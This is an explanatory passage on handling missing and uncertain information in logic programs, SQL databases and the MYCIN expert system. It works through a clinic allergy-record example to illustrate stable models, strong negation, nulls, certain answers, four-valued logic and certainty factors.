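- Position a is winning only if b is not, and b is winning only if a is not. Neither operation settles either statement, so both are undefined.

In this game, "undefined" is a sensible result. From a or b, the players can only move back and forth forever, and nobody wins.

Under the cautious builder's rule, whether Ben has an allergy is undefined, and so is whether he may receive penicillin. It is still true that Ana has an allergy. Brass compares the third value, "undefined", to an error marker that keeps a problem from affecting unrelated conclusions.

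However, "undefined" appears only when the rules make a statement depend on its own negation, or on another statement that does. It indicates a loop in the rules, not a missing record, so the builder can't use it to tell whether a nurse asked Ben. If the clinic removes the cautious rule, Ben's blank makes his allergy false, just as it does under the closed-world assumption.

### Several stable models, or none

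Gelfond and Lifschitz took a different approach in 1988. Their *stable-model semantics* starts from a guess about which facts are true and tests it against the program:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not B" where the guess makes B true.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions, since the guess already satisfies them.
3. Work out the facts that the remaining rules imply. These rules contain no "not", so there is exactly one smallest set.
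4. If that set is the same as the guess, the guess is a *stable model*.

Dev's entry makes a good test. A rule in an ordinary logic program has a single conclusion, so "penicillin or ibuprofen" doesn't fit in one. A builder can instead write the two defaults whose results depended on the order in which a program applied them:

allergic(Dev, penicillin) ← not allergic(Dev, ibuprofen)

allergic(Dev, ibuprofen) ← not allergic(Dev, penicillin)

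| Guess about Dev's allergies | What is left of the rules | Facts they imply | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither drug | both conclusions, without conditions | both allergies | no |
| penicillin only | the penicillin conclusion | penicillin only | yes |
| ibuprofen only | the ibuprofen conclusion | ibuprofen only | yes |
| both drugs | nothing | neither allergy | no |

The order of application no longer matters, because the test keeps both outcomes. Gelfond and Lifschitz interpret stable models as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold". *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024) also interprets individual rules in terms of belief, so that the penicillin rule for Dev means that a reasoner who does not believe Dev is allergic to ibuprofen should believe Dev is allergic to penicillin.

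The cautious builder's rule has no stable model. If we guess that Ben is allergic, the guess deletes the rule, so nothing implies the allergy. If we guess that he is not, the guess removes only the rule's negated condition, so the rule implies the allergy. Since a stable model has to cover the whole program, the clinic also loses its answers about Ana. The well-founded semantics is more useful here because the clinic loses only its answer about Ben.

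In the 1988 paper, the semantics applied only to programs with exactly one stable model. Gelfond and Lifschitz saw no reasonable way to choose between two symmetrical models like Dev's. Later researchers made use of programs with several stable models in *answer set programming*, where a program describes a problem and each stable model is a solution. Lifschitz notes in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that sophisticated software for finding stable models came only years after the theory, which several people had invented independently.

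Answer set programs use both kinds of loop deliberately, as *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains. A loop through an even number of "not"s, such as Dev's, generates alternative possible worlds. A loop through an odd number can eliminate them. Suppose a test shows that Dev tolerates ibuprofen. The clinic can add:

fault ← allergic(Dev, ibuprofen) ∧ not fault

In the ibuprofen world, the rule reduces to "fault if not fault", which has no stable answer, so that world is ruled out. The rule never applies in the penicillin world, which is the only model left.

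Before the test, a doctor who asks about Dev has to decide how to read two models. *Credulous* reasoning accepts whatever holds in at least one of them, and *sceptical* reasoning accepts only what holds in all. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) uses the sceptical reading to define what a program entails, and *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether language models can follow either reading on request. That Dev is allergic to penicillin follows only under the credulous reading. Under both readings, he is allergic to at least one of the two drugs. For a prescription, the credulous reading of "is he allergic?" is safer, since a possible allergy is enough reason to hold back a drug.

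The well-founded semantics can't conclude that Dev has at least one of the two allergies. It leaves each allergy undefined, and because it does not reason by cases, it leaves "penicillin or ibuprofen" undefined too. But it always gives exactly one result, and Apt and Bol note that some of these semantics take only polynomial time to compute when the rules contain no variables. The two approaches differ only on programs with troublesome loops. When the well-founded semantics leaves nothing undefined, its result is also the only stable model.

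### Proving that no train is coming

Neither semantics helps with Ben's blank. In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (1991), Gelfond and Lifschitz argue that traditional logic programs cannot deal directly with incomplete information. They therefore add a second negation, written ¬, which a program has to store or derive like any other fact. They called it "classical negation", but *strong negation* has become a common name.

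Their example, which came from McCarthy, is a school bus that may cross railway tracks if no train is approaching. A programmer could write the condition in either of two ways:

cross ← not train

cross ← ¬train

With "not train", the bus crosses whenever the program cannot prove that a train is coming. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) points out that the sensors may be silent because they are faulty. With "¬train", the bus crosses only if the program can prove that no train is coming, for instance from working sensors that report a clear track.

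Gomez Alvarez, in *Problem Solving and Search in Artificial Intelligence*, works out the stable models of these rules. If the program holds no other information, the "not train" rule lets the bus cross and the "¬train" rule doesn't. Storing ¬train as a fact lets it cross under the stricter rule as well. So does adding this rule:

¬train ← not train

This rule makes a closed-world assumption for trains alone, and it brings the danger back, because the program again treats a failure to prove that a train is coming as proof that the track is clear. But it also lets a builder decide for each relation whether to make that assumption. A timetable program could include the rule for flights, where the records are complete, and leave it out for delays.

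A program with both negations can also act on not knowing. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* (2014) uses a version of the crossing with three outcomes:

cross ← ¬train

wait ← train

listen ← not train ∧ not ¬train

The third rule applies when the program can prove neither that a train is coming nor that none is. In the clinic, the corresponding actions would be to give penicillin, to withhold it, and to ask the patient. If a nurse asked Ben about penicillin and recorded that he had no allergy, the software can derive ¬allergic(Ben, penicillin) and recommends giving it. If nobody asked, it can derive neither allergic(Ben, penicillin) nor its negation, so it recommends asking him.

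Dev's result is different. The software doesn't recommend giving him penicillin in either stable model. In the model where penicillin caused his reaction, it recommends withholding the drug. In the other, it can prove neither that he is allergic to penicillin nor that he isn't, so it recommends asking.

Strong negation also lets a program distinguish deleting a fact from denying it. Once a train has passed, the program should stop deriving "train". If the programmer does this by storing ¬train, the bus may drive in front of the next train. The safe update removes the grounds for "train" and stores nothing in its place, so the bus must check again before crossing. Likewise, after deleting a penicillin entry that belonged to another patient, the clinic should ask about penicillin before prescribing it.

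The drawback is that somebody has to enter the negative facts, which the closed-world assumption had made unnecessary. Entering them also makes contradictions possible. Ana's original entry lists a penicillin allergy, and the later note records that she took penicillin without a reaction. If the clinic stores these as "allergic" and "¬allergic", the program's only stable model in the construction Gomez Alvarez presents contains every statement and its negation, so the software could derive that Ben is allergic to latex.

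A builder can avoid this by treating Ana's entry as grounds for a default conclusion:

allergic(x, penicillin) ← entry(x, penicillin) ∧ not tolerated(x, penicillin)

The later note is then what *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* calls a *weak exception*, which blocks the default without establishing the opposite. The software can no longer prove that Ana is allergic, and it has no proof that she isn't, so it recommends asking her.

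## Recording the gap as a value

Cara's entry needs different treatment from Ben's blank because the clinic knows that she has an allergy, but not to what. Deleting her row would lose that fact. A database can instead keep the row and put a *null*, a marker for a missing value, where the substance would go.

The main advocate of nulls was Edgar Codd, the IBM researcher who invented relational databases, which hold all their data in tables. Programmers had been marking gaps with ordinary values they chose themselves, such as a blank for a name or −1 for a weight, and software can easily treat such a value as data. If two patients weigh 70 kg and 80 kg and a third has −1 in the weight column, a program that doesn't exclude the −1 computes an average of about 50 kg. Codd wanted a single marker that was distinct from every ordinary value, including zero and the blank, and worked the same way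 in every column.

Codd also proposed handling nulls with Kleene's *three-valued logic*, which adds "unknown" to true and false. *Do We Need Many-valued Logics for Incomplete Information?* (Console, Guagliardo and Libkin, 2019) traces this idea to an article he published in 1975. SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, adopted both the null and the logic.

SQL has only one null, although people had proposed more. *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a committee of ANSI, the American standards body, had suggested 14 meanings for a null before SQL existed. In the late 1980s, two documents from the SQL standardisation process proposed letting users define their own nulls, with the ordinary null as a fallback, but the standard did not adopt the proposal.

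### Three truth values

If a query compares Cara's null with "penicillin", SQL gives the comparison the value "unknown". Comparing two nulls also gives "unknown", since the missing values may differ. To find nulls, a programmer has to use a special test, IS NULL, which is always true or false.

Most queries combine several comparisons, so the logic needs rules for "and", "or" and "not":

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
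|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

The order of A and B does not matter. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. An easy way to remember these rules is to write false as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1. "And" then takes the smaller number, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the number from 1.

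A SQL query returns a row only if the query's condition is true for that row, and drops it if the result is false or unknown. The user therefore sees only two outcomes, even though SQL computes with three values. A test for language models can instead offer "unknown" as a separate answer.

### Two queries about Ana and Cara

Suppose the table "allergies" has two rows, (Ana, penicillin) and (Cara, null). The first query asks for patients whose substance is penicillin or is not penicillin:

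```
SELECT patient FROM allergies
WHERE substance = 'penicillin' OR substance <> 'penicillin'
```

For Ana, the condition is "true or false", which is true. For Cara, both comparisons involve the null, so the condition is "unknown or unknown", which is unknown. SQL returns only Ana. But Cara's missing substance must be either penicillin or something else, and she meets the condition in both cases.

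The second query asks which of penicillin and ibuprofen no patient is allergic to. The two drugs are in a table called "drugs", and SQL offers two common ways of writing the query. One uses NOT EXISTS:

```
SELECT name FROM drugs
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM allergies WHERE substance = name)
```

SQL runs the inner query once for each drug. For penicillin, the inner query finds Ana's row, so NOT EXISTS is false and SQL drops penicillin. For ibuprofen, the comparison with Ana's substance is false and the comparison with Cara's is unknown. The inner query therefore returns no rows, so NOT EXISTS is true and SQL returns ibuprofen.

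The other way uses NOT IN:

```
SELECT name FROM drugs
WHERE name NOT IN (SELECT substance FROM allergies)
```

Here the inner query produces the list (penicillin, null), and SQL checks each drug against it. For ibuprofen, the check works out as follows:

not (ibuprofen = penicillin or ibuprofen = null)
= not (false or unknown)
= not unknown
= unknown

SQL therefore drops ibuprofen. It also drops penicillin, because "not (true or unknown)" evaluates to false. The result is empty. A single null has made two queries that most people would read as the same question return different answers.

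### Certain answers

To say which result is right, one needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on SQL. Database theorists have used one since the late 1970s. They treat a table with nulls as a description of many possible worlds, each of which replaces every null with an actual value. A *certain answer* is one that the query returns in all of them:

certain(Q, D) = the intersection of Q(D′) over all possible worlds D′ of D

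Here Q is the query and D the database. If the clinic tracks only penicillin, ibuprofen and latex, Cara's null gives three possible worlds:

| Cara's substance | Penicillin or not penicillin? | Drug no patient is allergic to |
|---|---|---|
| penicillin | Ana, Cara | ibuprofen |
| ibuprofen | Ana, Cara | none |
| latex | Ana, Cara | ibuprofen |
| **Certain answers** | Ana, Cara | none |

(Cara's entry earlier left seven combinations of allergies open, because she might have had others that nobody wrote down. The usual definition fills in the nulls but adds no rows, which amounts to a closed-world assumption about everything except the missing values.)

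By this standard, SQL makes two kinds of mistake. The first query misses Cara, which is a *false negative*. The NOT EXISTS version of the second query returns ibuprofen, which is a *false positive* because Cara may be allergic to it. The NOT IN version is correct. For a clinic choosing a painkiller to keep in every treatment room, the false positive is more dangerous.

An empty list of certain answers can mislead. Libkin's lecture slides *Incomplete Information* describe three missiles aimed at American cities and two active interceptors. The database records the first missile as one interceptor's target and has a null for the other's. A NOT IN query for missiles that are not being intercepted returns nothing. This is the correct list of certain answers, since either of the other two missiles might be the second interceptor's target. But two interceptors can't stop three missiles, so the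 answer to "Is any missile getting through?" is certainly yes. An operator who took the empty list for an all-clear would be wrong. Dev's "penicillin or ibuprofen" has the same structure.

### When treating a null as a value works

A database can often find the certain answers to a query without checking every possible world. It can treat each null as an ordinary value different from every other value, run the query as usual, and delete any answer that contains a null. In *Coping with Incomplete Data*, Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020) credit Imielinski and Lipski (1984) with showing that this *naive evaluation* returns exactly the certain answers for queries built from equality tests, "and", "or" and "there is some", without "not" or "for all".

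The reason is that such a query checks only for matches. Replacing each null with an actual value keeps equal entries equal, so any match in the table with nulls is also present in every possible world. Conversely, one possible world replaces each null with a new value that appears nowhere else. That world has the same pattern of matches as the original table, so any answer that naive evaluation doesn't return is also missing there and therefore isn't certain.

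Imielinski and Lipski's result applies even if the same unknown value occurs in several places. Suppose Cara reacted to the contents of an unlabelled bottle that is now in cabinet 4. The clinic can put the same *marked null*, ⊥₁, in her allergy entry and in the stock list. The query "Who is allergic to something in cabinet 4?" then correctly returns Cara. With SQL's single null, the query would miss her, because SQL treats a comparison between two nulls as unknown even when both stand for the same substance.

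Naive evaluation is unreliable for queries with negation. If the query is "Who is allergic to something other than penicillin?", it returns Cara, because ⊥₁ and "penicillin" are different entries. But ⊥₁ could stand for penicillin, in which case she should not be on the list. Later researchers extended the result to some queries with "every", such as "Which patients are allergic to every drug in this table?", but no such extension can cover all queries.

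### Why certain answers are expensive

For queries with negation, a program could in principle check every possible world. If 20 patients have entries like Cara's and each null could be any of three substances, there are 3²⁰ worlds, or about 3.5 billion. A well-designed program can skip many of them, but the 2018 version of *Incomplete Information* shows why it can't always find a shortcut.

The argument uses a well-known puzzle about points joined by lines. The puzzle is to colour every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The database represents each point by its own marked null and stores each line as a row containing the nulls for its two ends. A possible world gives every point a colour, and there may be any number of colours. The query is "Are there at least four colours, or is there a line whose ends have the same colour?" The answer is "no"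 only in a world that uses at most three colours and gives the ends of every line different colours, which is a solution to the puzzle. So "yes" is a certain answer exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

A program that always found certain answers quickly could therefore settle every such puzzle quickly, but no known algorithm does that for all large cases. Finding certain answers is a *coNP-complete* problem. SQL's core queries belong to a much easier class, which provably excludes this problem, so SQL's method of evaluation cannot return exactly the certain answers to every query. If the possible worlds may contain additional rows, as under the open-world assumption, finding certain answers becomes undecidable for some queries, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case.

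### Keeping "unknown" until the end

SQL can't be exactly right at an acceptable speed, so in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, Libkin (2015) set out to eliminate the false positives and accept some false negatives. He traced the false positives to the point where an inner query returns its result to the outer query. In the NOT EXISTS query, the comparison between ibuprofen and Cara's null is unknown, so the inner query drops her row just as it would if the comparison were false. The outer query therefore treats the unknown as false and negates it to true.

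NOT IN has the same flaw when a query uses it twice. Suppose a programmer looks for drugs that some patient *is* allergic to by listing the drugs that are not in the result of the earlier NOT IN query. That result was empty, so SQL now returns both penicillin and ibuprofen. Nobody on the list has a known ibuprofen allergy, so the answer is right only if Cara's substance is ibuprofen.

Libkin's revised evaluation keeps the truth tables but changes when a basic statement counts as false:

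- A row is in a table if it is stored there. It is not in the table only if no way of filling in the nulls would make it equal to a stored row. Otherwise, its membership is unknown.
- Two entries are equal if they are the same value or the same marked null. They are different only if both are known values and differ. Otherwise, their equality is unknown.

The row (Cara, ibuprofen) is not stored, but (Cara, ⊥₁) would match it if ⊥₁ were ibuprofen. The statement that someone is allergic to ibuprofen therefore evaluates to unknown, and so does its negation. The evaluation doesn't return ibuprofen, however the programmer writes the query. Libkin proved that everything it returns is a certain answer.

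The first query still fails, because Cara's condition is "unknown or unknown" under the new rules too. No change to the truth tables could fix this. "Penicillin or not penicillin" is certain for Cara and "penicillin or ibuprofen" is not, yet both join two unknown parts with "or". A truth table uses only the values of the parts, so it must give both statements the same result.

A null in Dev's entry would record that he has some allergy but lose the detail "penicillin or ibuprofen". *Conditional tables* can represent that detail by attaching a condition to each row. Dev gets a penicillin row that holds if x ≠ 1 and an ibuprofen row that holds if x ≠ 2, where x is an unknown number. If x is 1, he is allergic only to ibuprofen; if it is 2, only to penicillin; and if it is anything else, to both. Such tables can represent the results of all the basic database operations, but Libkin's slides describe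 them as very hard to deal with, since the conditions accumulate as a query combines rows.

### What correctness costs

Libkin's method for translating queries had good theoretical properties, but its first implementation was not usable. To handle negation, the method had to build a list of every row that was certainly *not* in a result, and that list can be enormous. Some translated queries ran out of memory on databases with fewer than 1,000 rows.

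Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, report on a better translation that they had tested in a 2016 feasibility study. To subtract one list from another, it keeps a row only if the row is certainly in the first list and matches nothing that could *possibly* be in the second. The possible rows are much easier to compute. For the clinic's query, the change amounts to one extra condition:

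```
SELECT name FROM drugs
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM allergies
                  WHERE substance = name OR substance IS NULL)
```

The inner query now finds Cara's row when it looks for ibuprofen, so the outer query no longer returns the drug.

The study tested four queries containing negation on a standard business benchmark with customers, orders and suppliers. The benchmark has no missing data, so Guagliardo and Libkin randomly replaced between 0.5% and 10% of the values with nulls, in the columns that allowed them. For each rate they generated 100 small databases and ran every query five times on each. Even with 0.5% nulls, every query returned false positives. In the worst cases, nearly all the answers were false positives. These were minimum figures, because the programs that checked the answers could miss some errors.

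Avoiding the errors often added little running time. On databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, two of the four translated queries took less than 4% longer than the originals. A third ran at about half its original speed on the smallest databases and a quarter on the largest. The fourth ran more than 1,000 times faster.

That speed-up is less impressive than it sounds. The query looked for customers with above-average balances who had never placed an order. If one order lacks a customer's name, any customer might have placed it, so we can't be certain that any particular customer never ordered. The translated query is faster because it stops and returns an empty list once it finds such an order, while the original goes on to compile wrong answers. The empty list would be no more useful to a sales department looking for people to call.

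Guagliardo and Libkin found that the translated queries returned every certain answer the originals did, in the tests where they could check. But Console and colleagues describe a later study in which the translation missed more correct answers as the share of missing data grew.

Another option is to relax the demand for certainty. If Cara's substance is equally likely to be any of 500 drugs, ibuprofen is a correct answer to the second query in 499 of the 500 worlds. As the number of possible values grows, the probability that it is correct approaches 1. Console and colleagues present a general version of this result. For queries that name no particular values, the probability of any given answer approaches either 1 or 0, and naive evaluation returns exactly the answers for which it approaches 1. The nested NOT IN query, by contrast, returned ibuprofen as a drug that somebody is allergic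 to, which is true in only one of the 500 worlds.

Neither assumption is safe for the clinic. The possible values are limited, and with only three substances the probability falls to two-thirds. Some drugs are also more likely than others to cause an allergy.

### What a null means

The discussion of certain answers so far assumes that a null means "there is a value, but we don't know it", but many users read nulls differently. Toussaint and colleagues surveyed 175 people, about three-quarters of them practitioners, and 94 finished the questionnaire. More than 85% of those who answered said that a null could mean that no value exists, while only about 40% said it could mean that a value exists but is unknown.

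In the same survey, 84.5% of respondents wanted more rows than SQL returns for NOT IN queries, and 78.3% agreed with its answer for NOT EXISTS. So most users preferred the behaviour that produces false positives. Toussaint and colleagues found no correlation between what people thought a null meant and which results they wanted, so the preference doesn't seem to come from reading Cara's null as "no allergy", which would make ibuprofen a correct answer. They suggest that users are more comfortable with two truth values.

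Codd came to think that one marker was too few. In a 1986 paper he separated missing information into applicable and inapplicable, and proposed a mark for each, the *A-mark* and the *I-mark*. Wikidata, a public knowledge base, has a similar pair of markers. Suppose the clinic gives every patient a row, and a nurse has established that Ben has no allergies. His substance would get an I-mark, because there is none to record, and Cara's would get an A-mark. A query for patients whose substance is or isn't penicillin should return Cara and not Ben, but SQL has to treat them the same way because it has only one null for both.

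Using two marks for missing values seemed to require a fourth truth value. Console, Guagliardo and Libkin report that Codd examined a four-valued logic in 1987 but eventually argued against it because it added complexity. *The Meaning of Null in Databases and Programming Languages* gives complexity as the main reason nobody implemented his suggestion, and objects that a value can be missing for many more than two reasons. Gottlob and Zicari (1988) added a third kind of null, "open", which exempts part of a database from the closed-world assumption. An open null would be suitable for Ben if nobody had asked him.

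### The case against nulls

Chris Date and Hugh Darwen, two prominent writers on relational databases, wanted to get rid of nulls. Date warned that "you can never trust the answers you get from a database with nulls". Darwen (2012) argues in *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL* that a table has no place for a row whose sentence is neither true nor false. Every table stands for a sentence with blanks, such as "patient ___ is allergic to ___". Each row fills the blanks with values that make the sentence true, and under the closed-world assumption, any values without a row make it false.

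Darwen also lists equations that users rely on but that can fail when the data contains nulls. One is that adding up two columns separately gives the same total as adding them row by row. Suppose a patient took 1 tablet on Monday morning, an unrecorded number on Monday evening, 2 on Tuesday morning and 3 on Tuesday evening. SQL skips nulls when it totals a column, so the morning and evening columns each come to 3, for a total of 6. But 1 plus a null is a null, so Monday's total is null, and SQL skips it when adding up the daily totals, which gives 5.

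His alternative is to give each kind of statement its own table. The clinic would have one table for patients with a known allergy (Ana, penicillin), one for patients with an allergy to something unidentified (Cara), and one for patients with no allergies (Ben, if a nurse has asked). Every row is then a true statement, two truth values are enough, and the clinic can add a table for any other reason information is missing. Date's appendix *A Relational Approach to Missing Information* also describes an approach with no nulls and only two truth values.

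Darwen concedes that existing software makes this awkward. Every patient must appear in exactly one of the three tables, and enforcing that in SQL takes long, clumsy rules. Adding a patient means updating several tables at once, which most SQL products did not support as a single step. Recombining the tables for display is likely to be very slow.

Splitting the tables also leaves whoever writes the query to account for missing information. A search for drugs absent from the table of known allergies returns ibuprofen, as NOT EXISTS did. To avoid this mistake, the programmer must remember to check whether the table of unidentified allergies is empty. But Darwen's design makes unidentified allergies easier to see, and it records *why* a value is missing, which SQL's null does not.

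Console, Guagliardo and Libkin offer each side some support. They started from what one can know about a statement across a set of possible worlds, and found six cases:

1. It is true in all of them.
2. It is false in all of them.
3. It is true in some and false in others.
4. It is true in at least one, and nothing more is known.
5. It is false in at least one, and nothing more is known.
6. Nothing is known.

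A logic with these six values describes missing information well, but database software could not use it because it violates laws that the software relies on to speed up queries. One such law is that "A and A" has the same value as A. If two different statements, A and B, are each true in some worlds and false in others, they may never be true together, so we can conclude only that "A and B" is false in some worlds. The truth table has to give "A and A" that same value, which is not the value of A, so the law fails. The largest part of the six-valued logic that includes "true" and obeys the laws is Kleene's three-valued logic, which SQL uses, so SQL's designers made a good choice at this level.

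Their second result favours Date and Darwen. In first-order logic, which corresponds to the core of SQL, additional truth values add no expressive power. For any query that uses them, and for each truth value, one can write an ordinary two-valued query that is true exactly when the original has that value. For example, "substance = 'penicillin'" is unknown exactly when "substance IS NULL" is true. The clinic's corrected NOT EXISTS query, with its IS NULL condition, expresses the NOT IN query in two-valued logic.

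This makes the third truth value unnecessary, but not the null, since the two-valued version still has to test for it. Console, Guagliardo and Libkin do not recommend removing three-valued logic from existing systems, because engineers have spent 40 years optimizing those systems around it and the two-valued versions may run more slowly.

### Told nothing and told both

All six cases assume that nothing is both true and false in the same world, so they don't cover contradictory records, such as Ana's penicillin entry and the later note that she took the drug without a reaction. If the only value between true and false is "unknown", her case looks the same as Ben's, although the clinic has two reports about her and none about him.

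In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic for a computer that receives information from several sources, any of which may be wrong. Its values depend on what the sources have reported. For the statement "this patient is allergic to penicillin", they are:

| Value | Reports that it is true | Reports that it is false | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| told true | yes | no | Ana, before the later note |
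| told false | no | yes | Ben, if he told a nurse that he tolerates penicillin |
| told nothing | no | no | Ben, if nobody asked him |
| told both | yes | yes | Ana, after the later note |

These are not the four values that Codd considered, which separated two reasons for a missing value and had no place for conflicting reports.

The connectives handle reports of truth and reports of falsity separately. "A and B" counts as reported true if both parts do, and as reported false if at least one part does. "A or B" counts as reported true if at least one part does, and as reported false if both do. "Not" swaps the two kinds of report. Belnap's "and" can give surprising results. If A is "told both" and B is "told nothing", then "A and B" is "told false", because A has been reported false and B has not been reported true. This is a reasonable summary of the reports, but a doctor shouldn't take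 it as evidence that "A and B" is false.

The main benefit is that a contradiction about one fact doesn't affect conclusions about unrelated facts. In the logic program with strong negation, storing both statements about Ana's penicillin allergy let the software derive that Ben is allergic to latex. Under Belnap's rules, Ana's allergy is "told both" and Ben's is still "told nothing", so the doctor can see the need to ask Ben about latex and compare Ana's two reports.

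Dev is no better off than under Kleene's logic. Neither of his possible allergies has a report of its own, so the truth table also gives "penicillin or ibuprofen" the value "told nothing", even though his entry reports an allergy to one or the other. For Ana, "told both" doesn't indicate which report to believe or how strong the evidence is for either.

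## Grading belief with certainty factors

The builders of MYCIN needed to represent how strong a piece of evidence was, which Belnap's four values cannot do. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) reviews nearly a decade of work on the program and its successors. Its chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that the physicians who supplied the rules seldom claimed certainty, instead using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The builders turned these phrases into numbers called certainty factors.

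MYCIN questioned a physician about a patient, worked out which bacteria were probably causing an infection, and recommended drugs. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, reproduces a consultation about a man with an unidentified organism in his blood. The physician reports that the organism is rod-shaped and Gram-negative, which is the result of a standard staining test. After many more questions MYCIN lists four candidates, and it recommends gentamicin because that one drug covers all four. The program had about 500 rules, of which this is a typical one:

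if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then it is Bacteroides (0.6)

### Why not ordinary probability

The builders first meant to use probabilities and to combine them with *Bayes' theorem*, as most diagnosis programs did. For a hypothesis h, such as a disease, and a piece of evidence e, such as a symptom, the theorem is:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the disease before anyone considers the symptom, and P(h | e) is its probability afterwards. The formula requires knowing how common the symptom is among patients with the disease and among patients in general. A hospital might be able to count these for one symptom, but ten yes-or-no symptoms can occur in 1,024 combinations, so a full description takes 1,023 probabilities for every disease.

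Programs avoided this by assuming that symptoms are independent of each other among patients with the same disease, which cuts the 1,023 probabilities to ten. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, calls this approach "idiot Bayes". The approach also assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases. Both assumptions were often wrong. Adams writes in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that even with them, most realistic applications needed an unmanageable number of estimates.

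Shortliffe and Buchanan gave another reason in their 1975 paper *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*. An expert had told them that three laboratory findings supported streptococcus to degree 0.7. If 0.7 were a probability, the same findings would give a probability of 0.3 that the organism was something else. The expert rejected this, seeing nothing in the findings that counted against streptococcus. The remaining 0.3 was therefore a lack of support, which ordinary probability does not represent separately.

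### Belief and disbelief

Shortliffe and Buchanan therefore measured support for a hypothesis and support against it separately:

MB(h, e) = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) if e makes h more probable, and 0 otherwise

MD(h, e) = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h) if e makes h less probable, and 0 otherwise

CF(h, e) = MB(h, e) − MD(h, e)

The *measure of belief*, MB, is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients are allergic to penicillin, and a history of rashes raises the probability to 46%. The doubt was 90 percentage points and the evidence removed 36 of them, so MB is 0.4. The *measure of disbelief*, MD, is the share of the original probability that the evidence removes. If a finding lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, MD is 0.5. The certainty factor is MB minus MD, and it runs from −1 (disproved) to 1 (proved).

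In practice, experts estimated most certainty factors directly instead of computing them this way. Physicians using MYCIN could also attach a whole number from −10 to 10 to an answer, and the program divided it by 10. Whole numbers were easier to type and less likely to be mistaken for probabilities.

The experts' numbers also reflected more than evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a rule about burn patients that favours the bacterium *Pseudomonas* over other likely culprits. The expert gave it extra weight because these infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 was also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly precise 20% or that whoever wrote the rule was only 20% sure of any connection.

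### The arithmetic

MYCIN combined these numbers by taking the smallest certainty factor for conditions joined by "and" and the largest for conditions joined by "or". To pass belief along a chain of rules, it multiplied each rule's factor by the combined factor of its conditions. Suppose the certainty factors are 1 for an organism being Gram-negative, 0.8 for its being rod-shaped and 0.5 for its being anaerobic. The smallest is 0.5, so the rule above supports Bacteroides with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

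When two pieces of evidence with factors x and y bear on the same hypothesis, the formula depends on their signs. This is the version that MYCIN's successors used from about 1977:

- x + y − xy, if both are positive
- x + y + xy, if both are negative
- (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|), if one is positive and the other negative

Ana's records provide an example, with invented numbers. A parent's memory of a childhood rash supports a penicillin allergy with a certainty factor of 0.4, and a letter from her former doctor supports it with 0.6. Together they give 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.76, because the second report removes 60% of the doubt that the first one left. The later note that she took penicillin without a reaction has a factor of −0.5, which lowers the total to (0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.52. The order in which the program receives the three reports doesn't change the result.

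The 1975 version would have given Ana 0.26, because it added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. If eight or nine rules supported a hypothesis with factors between 0.4 and 0.8, the total approached 0.999, but oddly, a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then cut it to 0.199. William van Melle's revised formula gives 0.995 in the same case.

Another oddity is that many weak rules add up to near-certainty under the formula for positive evidence. Ten rules with a factor of 0.1 give 0.65, and thirty give 0.96. The result also depends on how a builder writes a rule. "If A or B or C, then D" with a factor of 0.5 gives D a factor of 0.5 even when A, B and C are all certain, but three separate rules, one for each condition, with the same factor give 0.875.

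### When the physician answers UNKNOWN

A physician could answer any of MYCIN's questions with UNKNOWN. In the consultation that van Melle reproduces, the program asks for the laboratory's identification of the organism, and the physician types UNKNOWN because the result is not back yet. The program then tries to infer the identity from its rules. If a rule required a fact that neither the other rules nor the physician could supply, MYCIN skipped that rule and tried others. Some rules had an "else" part, a conclusion to draw when the conditions were false, but an UNKNOWN answer did not trigger it. Unlike a Prolog program, MYCIN did not treat a missing answer as a "no" by default.

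Physicians could also give partial answers. When asked whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs, they could enter 6 for clumps, 3 for chains and −8 for pairs. A physician limited to "yes", "no" and "unknown" would probably have typed UNKNOWN and conveyed none of this information.

MYCIN counted a condition as satisfied only if its certainty factor was above 0.2. Its builders chose this threshold by trial, mainly to keep the program from asking a string of questions about possibilities with hardly any support. Rules could also use the threshold to test whether a fact was known. A yes-or-no fact counted as known if its certainty factor was above 0.2 or below −0.2.

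Builders could choose between two kinds of negative test as well. Novak, in *TMYCIN Expert System Tool*, documents them for a small program modelled on MYCIN's software, which stores an UNKNOWN answer with a certainty of 0. Here is how the tests treat the statement "this patient is allergic to penicillin":

| Test | Succeeds if the factor is | Ana, before the later note (0.76) | Ben, if nobody asked (0) | Ben, if he answered no (−1) |
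|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAME | above 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| NOTSAME | 0.2 or less | no | yes | yes |
| THOUGHTNOT | below −0.2 | no | no | yes |
| KNOWN | above 0.2 or below −0.2 | yes | no | yes |

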